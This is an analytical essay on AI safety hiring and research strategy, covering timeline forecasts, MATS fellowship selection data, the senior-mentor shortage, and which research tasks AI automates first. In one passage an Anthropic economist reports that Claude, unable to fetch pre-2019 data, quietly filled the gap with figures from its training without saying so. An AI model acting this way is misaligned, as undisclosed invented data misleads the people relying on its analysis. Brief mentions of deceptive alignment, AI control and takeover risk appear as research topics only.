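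Naam's claim about growth is therefore more important. He finds that the length of real tasks AI could complete at OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. A few months at one company is a short record, but if the slower growth continues, a three-year training programme could be a sensible investment. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the recent acceleration. They leave open how much of it came from AI.

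All the fast forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. A slowdown would give safety researchers more time, but a field that had stopped recruiting would have fewer people to use that time. Some organisers have defended outreach to students on these grounds. They concede that students may contribute little if AI arrives as soon as these forecasts predict, but want them to be ready if it doesn't.

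### Whether to plan for the short scenario

A funder who knew the probability of each scenario would still have to decide which to prepare for. In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026), a rough research note, Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor question the common argument for concentrating on short timelines, which is that few others are preparing for them and the risk of AI taking over is higher. They compare scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and ask how much good a given effort would do in each. They call this "leverage", and a funder choosing between scenarios has to multiply it by each scenario's probability.

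For work that reduces the risk of an AI takeover, leverage is the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of the future if no takeover happens. A world that gets superintelligence in 2027 might avoid a takeover and still go badly, for example because a handful of people seize power. Later dates leave more time to prepare for this, but they also make it more likely that an authoritarian government will lead in AI. Taylor and MacAskill each guessed the probabilities of several such failures and multiplied them together to estimate the value of a future without a takeover. That future was 29% more valuable in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 scenario by Taylor's estimate, and 54% by MacAskill's. Someone would have to expect to reduce takeover risk by that much more in the 2027 scenario to prefer working on it.

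These numbers are guesses, and MacAskill and Taylor say that guessing on a different day could have reversed the result. Their distinction between kinds of resources is more useful. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start work now probably meet the threshold for focusing on short timelines. Funders probably don't, because money takes time to turn into researchers and organisations. Between 2027 and 2035, a community growing by 10% to 25% a year, their range for effective altruism's past growth, would grow to two to six times its size. By then money might also buy large amounts of human-level AI labour.

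They thought outreach to high school and college students much less valuable if AI research is automated in 2027 than in 2035 or 2045. That doesn't settle whether to pay for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the same money can train either one experienced engineer or three students. The engineer reduces takeover risk by two units in the 2027 scenario and one in the 2035 scenario, by which time more people are working on the problem. The students arrive too late for 2027 but reduce risk by one unit each in 2035. Count the future as 1.4 times as valuable in the 2035 scenario, which is between the two estimates, and let *p* be the probability of the 2027 scenario. The engineer is then worth

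2*p* + 1.4(1 − *p*),

and the students are worth 4.2(1 − *p*). The students are the better choice if *p* is below about 58%. With Mowshowitz's probability the funder would train the students, while someone more confident than that in a 2027 date might train the engineer. Different guesses about what each recruit achieves would move the threshold a long way, so the probability alone can't decide the matter.

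### Pointing AI at unfinished research

Another reply, made in the 2025 post *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, is that an alignment project that would take people 20 years can still be worth starting even if AI will take over the research in three. AI could be told to finish the project, and people can direct it better when they already understand the subject. Without the unfinished work, they would have to rely more on AI's own judgement about what to study. The post is about subjects such as agent foundations, the theoretical study of what goal-directed systems are and how they reason. The argument matters less for work on the internals of language models, which is more likely to be useful soon anyway.

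The argument holds even if timelines are short, but only if someone directs AI to do the research. One commenter expected the leaders of AI companies to make that choice, so an agenda they don't respect would not be pursued. On this view, researchers should make their agendas credible and postpone projects that need a lot of engineering until AI makes engineering much easier. Another commenter thought company leaders hardly mattered, because outside researchers could use publicly available models to pursue whatever they liked.

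This disagreement depends on whether outsiders will have access to the strongest models. Companies might keep most of their computing power for their own research once AI can do it, or stop selling their strongest models because of the risk of misuse. A lead of a few months would also matter more if progress accelerated. In a remark Mowshowitz quotes, the forecaster Peter Wildeford pointed out that by November 2026 the companies had internal models more powerful than those they sold. Outsiders could still do a lot with the public models, but this gap supports the commenter who worried about company leaders.

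A critic in the same discussion guessed that short timelines still reduce the value of long-term research by a factor of ten. Work on distant theory takes time from testing existing systems or working on policy. If the theory is wrong, handing it to AI could entrench the mistake. Researchers who have spent years on a subject also have a motive to believe that AI will finish it. The argument for long-term research that AI could later finish is strongest when the research clarifies a question or shows how to check an answer, since either makes the rest easier to hand over.

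It also does much more for existing researchers than for recruits. Someone who already understands agent foundations can write down a clearer version of the problem this year. A beginner may need several years before she can improve on what others have written, and AI may have taken over the research by then.

### When a newcomer should choose something else

In June 2025 a LessWrong user accepted that current research has some value even if timelines are short, but thought that training new researchers has none if timelines are short enough. The user asked when people should stop pursuing technical safety careers, assuming that AI can eventually do alignment research safely and well enough to make human effort obsolete. If it never can, the user argued, people should carry on until they solve alignment or lose control. But if such an AI arrived the next day, there would be little point in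 running the MATS training program that summer.

The user's partial answer was that people might work usefully beside AI for anything from weeks to years, but that there would be few jobs managing large numbers of AI researchers, and beginners probably shouldn't get them. The user thought newcomers might do more good by trying to ensure that companies use these AI researchers to solve alignment before building something they can't control. The user also wanted an early warning sign, such as AI that can design benchmarks within twelve months. AI could not yet do this in METR's tests of November 2026.

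As a rough estimate from Kokotajlo's 2025 probabilities, a student who could immediately start other useful safety work, such as helping to run a research organisation, would expect about 4.5 full years of it by the end of 2035. If she first spent three years training as a researcher, she would expect 2.6 working years, so her research would have to be worth about 1.75 times as much per year as the other work to justify the wait. It would have to be worth 3.2 times as much if training took six years, and 1.2 times as much if it took one.

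Moving more probability into the first year barely changes these ratios, because she completes no full year of work on any path if automation comes that soon. The ratios rise steeply if she rules out a long delay. With a 60% chance of automation in the first year, 30% in the second and 10% in the third, her research after one year of training would have to be worth five times as much per year as the other work, and three years of training would never pay off. To turn down the training on these grounds, she has to be confident that there won't be a long delay, not just think that automation may well come soon.

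## Late 2025: what employers said about junior and senior hires

In the last quarter of 2025, MATS asked employers for a second time whom they wanted to hire. John Teichman held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders at AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. The interviewees said the field had plenty of able juniors but too few senior researchers to supervise them.

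Teichman presented his report as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. MATS picked the organisations, fewer of the interviews concerned governance, and he rarely says how many people held a given view. The report is good evidence of how employers explain their own hiring, but weak evidence of how common each explanation is.

### Why employers with money turn juniors away

A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before quality suffers. An organisation with money for five new posts may therefore be able to supervise only one new hire. It looks for people who need almost no supervision, usually experienced researchers who can set their own agenda and contribute at once. It also becomes more afraid of hiring mistakes, because a bad hire uses up senior time it can't replace.

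To avoid hiring mistakes, the employers interviewed relied on having worked with a candidate directly, or on a strong recommendation from a colleague they knew, more than on credentials, interviews or even publications. They learned little from ordinary academic references, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". A junior candidate who has never worked under anyone the employer knows therefore can't easily show that she would need little supervision. A fellowship gives her a mentor who can vouch for her, but some employers thought three months was too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision.

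A rough calculation suggests that supervision could be scarce. McAleese counted about 600 technical safety staff in 2025. If a third could supervise and each took two juniors, the field would have 400 supervised places. If juniors needed two years to become independent, about 200 places would open each year. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Weronika Zurek, 2026) gives an estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 people finishing research fellowships in 2026. The field has grown since McAleese's count and the other numbers are guesses, but even with three times as many places, most of those fellows would not get one.

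The shortage also perpetuates itself, because unsupervised juniors are less likely to become seniors who supervise others. Some larger organisations instead had senior people with time to spare, but internal headcount limits stopped them from hiring.

MATS suggests that every fellow leave with a structured evaluation from their mentor, covering research judgement, speed, communication and independence. Its own selection data give some reason to doubt how useful these evaluations would be. MATS reports that when mentors score fellows on four separate qualities, a single overall impression accounts for 60% to 70% of the variation, so four scores may give an employer little more information than one. References from AI safety organisations predicted who got a place better than other references did, but they predicted mentors' later ratings only modestly. That test is somewhat unfair, because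 mentors could rate only admitted fellows, who probably differ less from one another than applicants do.

### How selective the fellowships are

In April 2026, Zurek, who was on a fellowship, collected everything she could find about hiring in AI safety. She had worked in the field for only four months and warned that she might lack context. Citing her own research, which was then unpublished, she reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Pivotal, which runs one of these fellowships, puts its own acceptance rate at about 3% and those of similar programmes at 1% to 5%.

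MATS accepted a larger share in summer 2026, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026).

| Stage | People | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed a first screen by a language model | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Could apply to particular mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor or group of mentors | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

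The biggest cut came when language models scored the applications against a set of criteria, before any mentor looked at them. MATS put 63 people on a waiting list whom mentors had ranked but it didn't offer a place. They are the clearest case of applicants who were good enough for a mentor but whom there was no place for, and there were half as many of them as there were offers.

Acceptance rates make the competition look worse than it is, because people apply to several programmes. Suppose 2,000 people each apply to the same ten programmes, each with 60 places. Every programme accepts 3%, but together they have places for 30% of the applicants. Nobody seems to have published a count of applicants across all programmes, so the true share is unknown. Zurek also found that many fellowships take fewer people than they have room for, so a lack of places can't fully explain the low acceptance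 rates. She suspects that hurried reviewers miss good candidates.

Figures on what fellows do afterwards seem at first to contradict Teichman's account. MATS says that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety and that 10% founded organisations. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni of several programmes, also gives a figure of roughly 80%, according to Zurek. But it covers only people who listed their fellowship on LinkedIn, and its author decided who counted as working in the field quickly and partly by eye. Zurek thinks the share across all fellowships could well be lower.

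Past placement rates are a poor guide to 2026. If 80% of 2,000 fellows found safety jobs within a year, they would add 1,600 people to a field that McAleese estimated at 1,100 in 2025, more than doubling it. The real number of newcomers is smaller because some fellows do several fellowships in a row, and some will take a while to find work. Still, either safety organisations are now growing much faster than their supervisors can handle, or many of these fellows will not find jobs.

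### What employers expected AI to change

Some teams at leading AI companies told MATS that their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and teams were moving towards AI agents that build whole features on their own. Senior engineers got much more out of these tools than juniors did, because they noticed when the AI had designed something badly and told it what to fix. Juniors often accepted the output as it was and built up tangled code that someone later had to rewrite.

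Employers expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. They expected research and strategic judgement, working with people, and directing AI systems to matter more. Most of the technical organisations thought Connectors, who create new research agendas, would become more valuable within two years. But they were still mostly asking for Iterators, who run experiments within an existing agenda.

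An employer can sensibly do both, because it needs someone to run this year's experiments whatever it expects to happen in 2028. Training programmes have to weigh current openings against the forecast. In summer 2026, MATS still gave technical execution 35% of the score it used to compare applicants for its largest track, with 50% for research skills and 15% for soft skills.

One reader asked how well the 2024 study had held up, and worried that the jobs for Connectors might never appear. MATS replied that it had not formally assessed this but thought the three types of worker remained useful, though the emphasis was shifting. AI companies still wanted Iterators, but admitted that AI would largely replace those skills within a few years. They were looking for people who combined the two roles, or for Iterators with exceptional research judgement. MATS wrote that, judging by the past, the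 new predictions were "directionally correct, but subject to change".

This answer is candid, but it gives little reason to trust the forecasts. Employers in 2024 disagreed about future needs, so they made no clear prediction that later events could confirm. The reader's worry about jobs is also still reasonable, because those employers wanted so few Connectors that doubling the demand would add very few jobs. Someone with a new agenda may have to persuade a funder instead of an employer.

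Anthropic's managers described a similar shift in June 2026, when the tools were much stronger. Co-founder Jack Clark said the company was hiring more senior people than before because AI multiplied the value of their ideas (*Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*, a Bloomberg podcast transcribed by The Transcript Desk). He said it was also hiring early-career people who were used to working with AI, though some teams were taking slightly fewer of them. The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, therefore goes further than Clark did.

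Clark also gave an example in which AI replaced engineers regardless of seniority. For a new team on AI and the rule of law, he had planned to hire engineers and then legal scholars. He hired only the scholars, because Claude could do enough of the engineering for them.

Anthropic's tests for applicants changed too. Its head of economics, Peter McCrory, said on the same podcast that economists once had to download data and analyze it by hand during the assessment. The company now wants to see whether they can direct a model through a messy task and judge its output. McCrory had learned why that judgment matters when Claude couldn't get data from before 2019 and filled the gap with figures from its training without saying so. Someone without a feel for the numbers could easily have missed this. Anthropic sells these tools, so it has a commercial reason to stress how much they can do, but it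 has at least changed its own hiring.

### Separating the mentor shortage from automation

Both causes make employers prefer senior people, and the MATS study runs them together. They call for different remedies, so a funder needs to know which is at work. One way to separate them is to write the weekly value of hiring a junior, before her salary, as

*w* − *hv*,

where *w* is the value of the work she produces, *h* is the number of hours of senior time she needs, and *v* is what an hour of that time would be worth elsewhere.

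Suppose, with invented numbers, that a junior hire produces 30 units of work a week and needs five hours of a senior researcher's time, worth 4 units an hour. She adds a net 10 units a week. If senior researchers become scarcer and an hour of their time becomes worth 6 units, she adds nothing, although her work is as good as before. The mentor shortage causes this drop without any AI involved, and more mentors would make her worth hiring again.

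Now suppose seniors are no scarcer, but AI doubles the value of their time from 4 to 8. Supervising the junior now takes senior time worth 40 units a week. If AI also doubles her output, to 60, she adds a net 20 and is a better hire than before. If her output rises only to 36, because much of her AI-written code needs rewriting, hiring her loses 4 units a week. So AI can make a junior more productive and still leave her not worth hiring. Her value as a hire depends on whether AI helps her about as much as it helps her supervisor, and the engineers in the MATS study suggest that it often doesn't.

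Expecting automation can also worsen the mentor shortage before any automation happens. The benefit of supervising a junior hire comes once she can work alone, so an employer who thinks AI will do her work in two years has little reason to spend a year training her.

There is stronger evidence that the mentor shortage shaped hiring in late 2025 than that AI did. Employers said the shortage was already limiting them, whereas much of what they said about AI was a forecast. AI may have more influence on hiring now, as Anthropic's account suggests, but few safety organisations have Anthropic's money or its access to the newest models.

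Job advertisements can't settle the question. *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (AIS Hiring Snapshot, 2026) found that 6% of the 69 roles open at eight safety organisations on 17 June 2026 were accessible to people early in their careers, and 46% had explicitly senior titles. Only 11 of the advertisements gave a minimum number of years of experience, and the median was four. Either cause could produce these numbers, and data from a single date can't show whether hiring changed as AI improved. The count also misses juniors whose mentors hire them straight from a fellowship without advertising.

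A third cause may be that employers are very cautious. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 25 interviews from 2026, 18 of them with experienced professionals trying to enter the field. One of these professionals went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. A hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 candidates in a round who looked ready to advance, yet posts in the field stay open for months. Several of the professionals had met employers who openly preferred leaving a post empty to risking a bad hire.

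If inexperience were the only obstacle, these people should have found work more easily. But most of them had not done safety research, so they couldn't have relieved the shortage of research mentors, and people who have struggled to get hired are likely to blame the process. Some employers also had good reason to be careful. One found that candidates with impressive records in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials. The interviews make it plausible that employers were too cautious, but they don't show how much of the problem this explains.

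### Research managers and other generalists

If a shortage of supervision is the main constraint, a good research manager can ease it. Suppose a senior researcher spends ten hours a week supervising two juniors, and half of that time goes to planning, deadlines and personal difficulties. If a manager took over that half, the researcher could supervise four juniors in the same time. A funder with $390,000 to spend on ten new fellows might do more good by paying for such a manager than by adding ten people who would have to wait for supervision. The manager would help much less if AI had already made the juniors' work redundant.

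Research managers are hard to find, according to 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, published in January 2026, because the job requires some familiarity with safety research, management experience and skill with people, and those who care about AI safety usually want to do the research themselves. But managers don't need to be great researchers, and former project managers and executive coaches can do the job well. Among the overlooked roles, 80,000 Hours also listed executives who have run teams of 30 or more, founders, communicators and people who build up the field. It expected mid-career managers to become more important as organisations delegate work to AI, because someone has to oversee the results and coordinate teams of people and AI systems.

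Zurek found similar gaps. Operations jobs are among the hardest to fill, especially senior ones such as head of operations or chief of staff. An empty post can stop an organisation from growing. Generalist posts attract plenty of applicants, but few who meet the employer's expectations. Organisations can hire accountants and lawyers from outside the field, but they want people who run programmes to know it already. Fellowships are the usual way to learn it, and most select for research skill.

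Zurek separately counted the skills attached to three years of advertisements on the 80,000 Hours job board in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026). Research was the most common, at 43% of all postings. Among 349 leadership posts, 52% called for management and only 9% for research. The counts show which skills employers advertise for, not which ones they can't find. She didn't break them down by year, so they can't show whether demand has moved away from execution.

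Employers may also require less experience than the word "senior" suggests. In a 2025 survey of 38 leaders of AI safety organisations, several said that talented people, or people with one to three years of relevant experience, could be ready for posts outside technical research after only a short course or fellowship, according to 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025). The hiring managers in BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* wanted people who could work independently from the start, but they could accept a few impressive projects as proof. BlueDot's course is free, but BlueDot still has an interest in finding that a course is what capable applicants lack.

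The three sources that agree about research managers all draw on Ryan Kidd of MATS, so they are closer to one well-informed source than to three. 80,000 Hours based its January list on a conversation with him, though it said other leaders were telling it much the same. Kidd also guided and edited the MATS study, and Zurek warns that most of her review draws heavily on him and his organisation.

MATS also trains the people these employers hire, so its finding that fellowships are crucial to hiring serves its own interests. Its forecast of falling demand for junior execution goes against those interests, because 107 of its 126 offers in summer 2026 went to people who had chosen the empirical track, alone or with other tracks, and much of the work on that track is running experiments. The forecast is therefore somewhat more credible as a report of what employers said, though the employers may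 still be wrong.

MATS has since added a track for founders and field-builders, which starts in autumn 2026, and moved to three fellowships a year. The new track should produce some of the people employers say they can't find. The extra fellowships will mostly add juniors who compete for the same supervisors, at least until some of those juniors are experienced enough to supervise others.

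## March 2026: the argument that judgement gains value as execution becomes cheap

The employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected to need fewer junior staff for execution within two to five years. A few months later, in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) expected the same change within 6 to 12 months. He concluded that the field should stop funding people to implement other people's ideas and instead fund senior researchers with good research judgement, along with tools that let each of them direct a lot of AI labour.

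David Demitri Africa is now a research scientist at Resolution, according to MATS's *David Demitri Africa*. Resolution is a nonprofit that plans to automate much of its alignment research. He wrote the note, dated 14 March, to plan the work of a team that did research and made grants. He probably worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, since he cites evidence from inside the institute and several members of its alignment team later left for Resolution. Much of his evidence is remarks by people at AI companies and research groups, so outsiders can't check all of it.

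### Which tasks AI takes over first

Africa thinks five properties determine how soon AI takes over a research task. It happens sooner if the output is easy to verify, the task is well specified, feedback comes fast, plenty of training data exists for that kind of work, and the task draws on few fields. These properties tend to occur together, so he sorts research into four categories.

| Category | Example from alignment | Africa's forecast in March 2026 |
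|---|---|---|
| Specified execution | Running a standard set of tests on a new model | AI does nearly all of it within 6 to 12 months |
| Open-ended technical work in one field | Designing a new test of whether a model flatters its users | On a middling trend, AI runs open-ended experiments alone by mid-2027, but not a whole research project |
| Formalisation | Defining "deceptive alignment" precisely enough to test for it | AI makes people perhaps twice as productive, with no bigger change within 18 months |
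| Strategic judgement | Deciding whether a research direction is worth pursuing | Probably the last to go, with no substantial automation within 18 months |

Formalisation means turning a vague worry into a precise question. Deceptive alignment, for example, is roughly the worry that a model behaves well in training only to avoid being changed. Suppose two researchers define this differently and each builds a test for her definition. Both tests run without errors, and the results don't show which definition captures the danger. An AI company can't easily train a model to write better definitions, because it has no automatic way to score them.

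Africa argues that formalisation is the bottleneck in most alignment research. Of the five research agendas his team was considering, three explicitly lacked the right precise questions. He also describes work at Google DeepMind on debate, a method in which AI models argue opposing sides of a question to help a judge reach the truth. The team was strong and had access to automation but still made slow progress, partly because of problems that were hard to foresee, such as jurors whose verdicts were too correlated.

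His evidence is much better for execution, where he could cite software benchmarks and the companies' accounts of their own work, than for formalisation or strategic judgement. He called the quantitative evidence on formalisation thin and asked readers to tell him of a good benchmark. For strategic judgement he relied mostly on the fact that nobody claimed to have automated it, which is weak evidence about the following 18 months. The remarks he collected are also mixed. He reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said poor judgement about what to pursue is the main bottleneck, but also that there is a key shortage of capable people to carry out projects.

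### Which research areas speed up first

A forecaster on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly asked which of ten research areas AI would speed up tenfold first. Five were in AI safety and five were in making AI more capable. The forecaster rated each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors and averaged these ratings with ones from three AI models. The forecaster gave the most weight to how clear the feedback is and whether labour or computing power limits progress.

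Agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model act as an agent, scored highest, at 7.35, and alignment theory scored lowest, at 4.04. The highest-scoring safety areas were tests for dangerous capabilities (5.93) and AI control (5.78), the effort to get useful work safely out of models that may be misaligned. The safety areas averaged 5.21 and the other areas 6.45, so the forecaster expects AI to speed up most work on capabilities before most work on safety.

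Even this modest gap depends on the rating for computing power, on which safety research did well because it needs more labour and fewer chips. Without that rating, the safety average would fall to about 4.0 and the other average would rise to about 7.3. Safety research is therefore well placed to use extra AI labour, if AI can do the work and people can tell whether the work was done properly.

The ratings are opinions the forecaster formed in about a week, and a commenter gave a good reason to doubt their order. To improve AI, developers have to measure how capable it is. Once models can do week-long tasks, a simple test of a new model takes a long time. Much safety research uses short experiments and would not slow down in the same way.

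A recruit can't use a ranking of areas to choose which tasks to learn, because every area contains work from all four of Africa's categories. For example, someone who joins an AI control team can spend her time running experiments that are already specified or deciding which attacks the experiments should include. The forecaster largely agreed with Africa about tasks, and advised people to concentrate on ideas and on working out how AI could cause harm, and to write proposals detailed enough for AI to execute.

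### An illustrative model with two tasks

A model with invented numbers shows how automating execution could change what each recruit adds. Suppose a research finding takes 80 hours of execution and 20 hours of judgement, and a working year has 2,000 hours. One researcher working alone makes 20 findings a year. If a senior researcher only judges and four juniors only execute, the five make 100, because the senior has time to judge 100 findings and the juniors have 8,000 hours to execute them. Each junior adds 20 findings. A fifth junior would add nothing, because the senior has no time left to judge more findings.

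Now suppose AI does all the execution at negligible cost, but the senior has to check its work. Judgement and checking together take her 25 hours per finding, so she makes 80 findings a year on her own. A second person who can judge and check adds another 80, while a junior who can only execute adds none if the junior's work would need as much checking as the AI's.

If the AI's work is harder to check and each finding takes a human judge 60 hours, the judge produces only 33 a year. If AI also judges well, it may produce 10,000 sound findings without help, and the 80 a human judge could add would raise the total by less than 1%.

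| Situation | One senior alone makes | An execution-only junior adds | A second capable judge adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do everything | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| AI executes, 25 human hours per finding | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| AI executes, 60 human hours per finding | 33 | 0 | 33 |
| AI executes and judges well | A tiny share of the total | 0 | Very little |

The zeros in the third column would not hold if the senior needed less time to judge and check a junior's work than AI's. Suppose the senior trusts a junior's work enough to spend only the original 20 hours on each finding, and the junior can execute 25 findings a year. If AI's work takes 60 hours to judge and check, the junior saves the senior 40 hours per finding, or 1,000 hours a year, which is enough for about 17 more findings. The junior is then worth nearly as much as before AI. If AI's work takes only 25 hours, the same junior adds just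 5 findings. Africa's advice to stop funding implementation therefore depends on AI's work being about as trustworthy as a person's.

A recruit could also help with the checking. Suppose 5 of the 25 hours go to checking that someone other than the senior can do. A recruit who can do it has time to check 400 findings a year, which would let four seniors make 100 each instead of 80. She would add 80 findings, as many as another judge would. She can be very useful without being able to set a research agenda, as long as she can do some of the work that still needs people.

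### When extra findings are worth less

Counting findings probably overstates how much AI adds to a judge's value, because the hundredth finding on a subject usually matters less than the first. In the model, AI raises a judge's yearly output from 20 findings to 80. That would quadruple the value of adding a second judge only if every finding were worth the same.

Suppose instead that the total value of research grows with the square root of the number of findings. Before AI, the second judge raised the total from √20 to √40, a gain of about 1.9. With AI, she raises it from √80 to √160, a gain of about 3.7, so she is worth twice as much. If each doubling of the number of findings adds the same value, AI doesn't change her worth, because she doubles the number with or without it. If total value grows even more slowly than that, AI makes her worth less.

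Africa's claim that good direction-setting becomes more valuable as execution gets cheaper therefore depends on there being enough important questions. If several agendas lack precise questions, as he says, further experiments on the existing ones may soon become less valuable. Someone who can formalise a neglected problem gives the AI a new subject to work on, where the first findings are still to be made. This supports his preference for people who can formalise problems, but not paying for more people to direct AI at the same few questions.

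Easier execution also widens the gap in output between excellent and average judges. If an excellent judge picks questions worth twice as much as an average judge's, the difference between them is worth 20 average findings a year when each produces 20, and 80 when each produces 80. Selecting the wrong people therefore loses more value.

### Adding to AI's work or multiplying it

In the LessWrong post *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, the poster starts from the common view that most safety research will happen shortly before superintelligence, when AI can do it. Call the human contribution *H* and AI's contribution *A*. On the additive model, total research is

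*R* = *H* + *A*,

and on the multiplicative model it is

*R* = *H* × *A*.

Suppose human effort *H* is 10 and AI's contribution *A* rises from 10 to 1,000. On the additive model, one more unit of human effort adds 1 both before and after the rise, which is negligible next to an AI contribution of 1,000. On the multiplicative model, it adds 10 before and 1,000 after. The poster thinks human experts will increasingly supervise AI the way professors supervise graduate students, and that the understanding people build now will therefore be worth far more later.

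The two-task model behaves like each of these models at different times. While AI only executes, total output is the number of human judges multiplied by what each can get done with AI. Once AI judges well enough to work alone, a person's findings only add to AI's. People who disagree about the two models may mostly disagree about how long AI will only execute.

One commenter expected a shortage of expert supervisors to matter less soon, because the limit would become whether developers can safely use their strongest models at all. They would rather work on scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI on work that people can't evaluate unaided), because progress there helps with every research question at once. The poster objected that nobody can measure whether such methods keep the chance of catastrophe constant as models get stronger. The commenter replied that one could instead compare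 how worried a safety team is about each plan. That is a rough measure, but companies have to make such decisions with the information they have. Even if the commenter is right, somebody has to develop and test the oversight methods, so this is more an argument about what recruits should work on than about whether to recruit them.

Another commenter called language models a "competence multiplier" and added that some people's competence could be negative. The commenter could get value from a model only when they almost knew the answer already, because convincing wrong answers usually came before the correct one. Someone who can't recognise the wrong answers could spread errors faster with AI than without it, which is a problem for any plan to give AI tools to many beginners.

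Vladimir Nesov's *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* defends unfinished research agendas. In the multiplicative model, these agendas preserve some of *H* for when *A* becomes very large, but only while AI would otherwise choose its questions badly.

### Mathematics moved faster than expected

Africa tentatively expected AI to automate well-specified mathematics and theory 6 to 12 months later than experimental machine learning. One reason was that people find it hard to check whether a theorist has simplified a problem in the right way, whereas an experimenter can partly make up for weak intuition by trying many things. If so, funders of theoretical work would need human researchers for longer.

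He used FrontierMath as one of his measures. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes it as a set of original problems by expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Tier 4 contains the 50 most difficult problems. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, so software can mark it. In March the best model, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored 38% on this tier, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Africa cites the same result as 37.5%, which is 18 of the 48 problems that Epoch keeps private.

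OpenAI claimed a score of 98% in *GPT-6 Astra*. In September, six months after the March argument, Astra solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

The March and September scores aren't quite comparable. In June, Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026), so some of the failures in March may have been due to flawed problems. If GPT-5.4 Pro had failed all 19 of these problems and would have solved all 12 corrected ones, its score would have been 30 out of 41, or 73%. Even on this most generous assumption, there was a large rise by September. OpenAI also funded the benchmark and has had access to 28 of the 48 private problems. But GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems OpenAI hadn't seen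 (55% against 25%), though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Results on open problems support the same conclusion. In August, OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten open problems, including questions in theoretical computer science about circuit complexity and lattices. The tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost about $2,000 in total at an earlier model's prices, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company had also tried other major problems without success.

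Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that such demonstrations are not a systematic study. They built a benchmark from 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which Bloom chose for their importance and difficulty. Each of five models got one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 per attempt. Astra solved two and the others solved none, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). With bigger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five, at a total cost of more than $220,000.

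This benchmark probably underestimates what the models can do, because they also had to write each proof in Lean, a programming language that lets software check proofs. One earlier AI proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Even so, the models still can't solve most important open problems at that price, even when somebody has stated the problems exactly.

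Africa's expected lag now looks wrong for mathematics problems that are already specified, so a funder should no longer assume that people who carry out theoretical work will stay useful longer than people who run experiments. His broader argument holds up better, because in all these tests a person had already chosen and stated the problem. Mowshowitz remarks that often the only barrier to a result is asking the right question and letting the model work on it. Resolution suggests that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics.

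Resolution has made theory the centre of its plan for automation because it thinks proofs and experiments catch different mistakes. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* claims that theory offers more sources of ground truth than work that only tries to raise an experimental score. This seems right once someone has stated a theorem. But a correct proof doesn't show whether the theorem's assumptions hold for a real AI system, and the forecaster who ranked alignment theory last did so mainly because it is hard to tell whether the field is making progress.

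### Time horizons since March

Africa also extrapolated METR's time horizons, starting from an estimate of 14.5 hours for the best model. The last column below shows the time horizons that his starting point and doubling times give for 20 November 2026, when METR published its update.

| Doubling time | Africa's figure for October 2026 | Africa's figure for April 2027 | Same assumptions on 20 November 2026 |
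|---|---|---|---|
| 210 days | 1.25 days | 2.5 days | 33 hours |
| 129 days | 2 days | 4 to 5 days | 56 hours |
| 90 days | 4 days | 15 to 18 days | 100 hours |

Africa's "days" work out to 24 hours of task time, so a four-day horizon is 96 hours, or more than two working weeks. His figures for the fastest case are also higher than his assumptions imply. Doubling every 90 days gives a horizon of about 2.5 days after six months and 10 days after a year.

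Press reports on METR's November update put recent models at tasks of about a working week. If that means 40 hours, it lies between Africa's slow and middle cases. This is a decent result for his forecast but not a strong test, because he had heard that 14.5 hours was too high, and METR's estimate for February's leading model was so uncertain that its interval covers two of the three November figures. Lee quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". In May, Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours, the upper edge of what METR could then measure, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. METR has since changed its tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their update that capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

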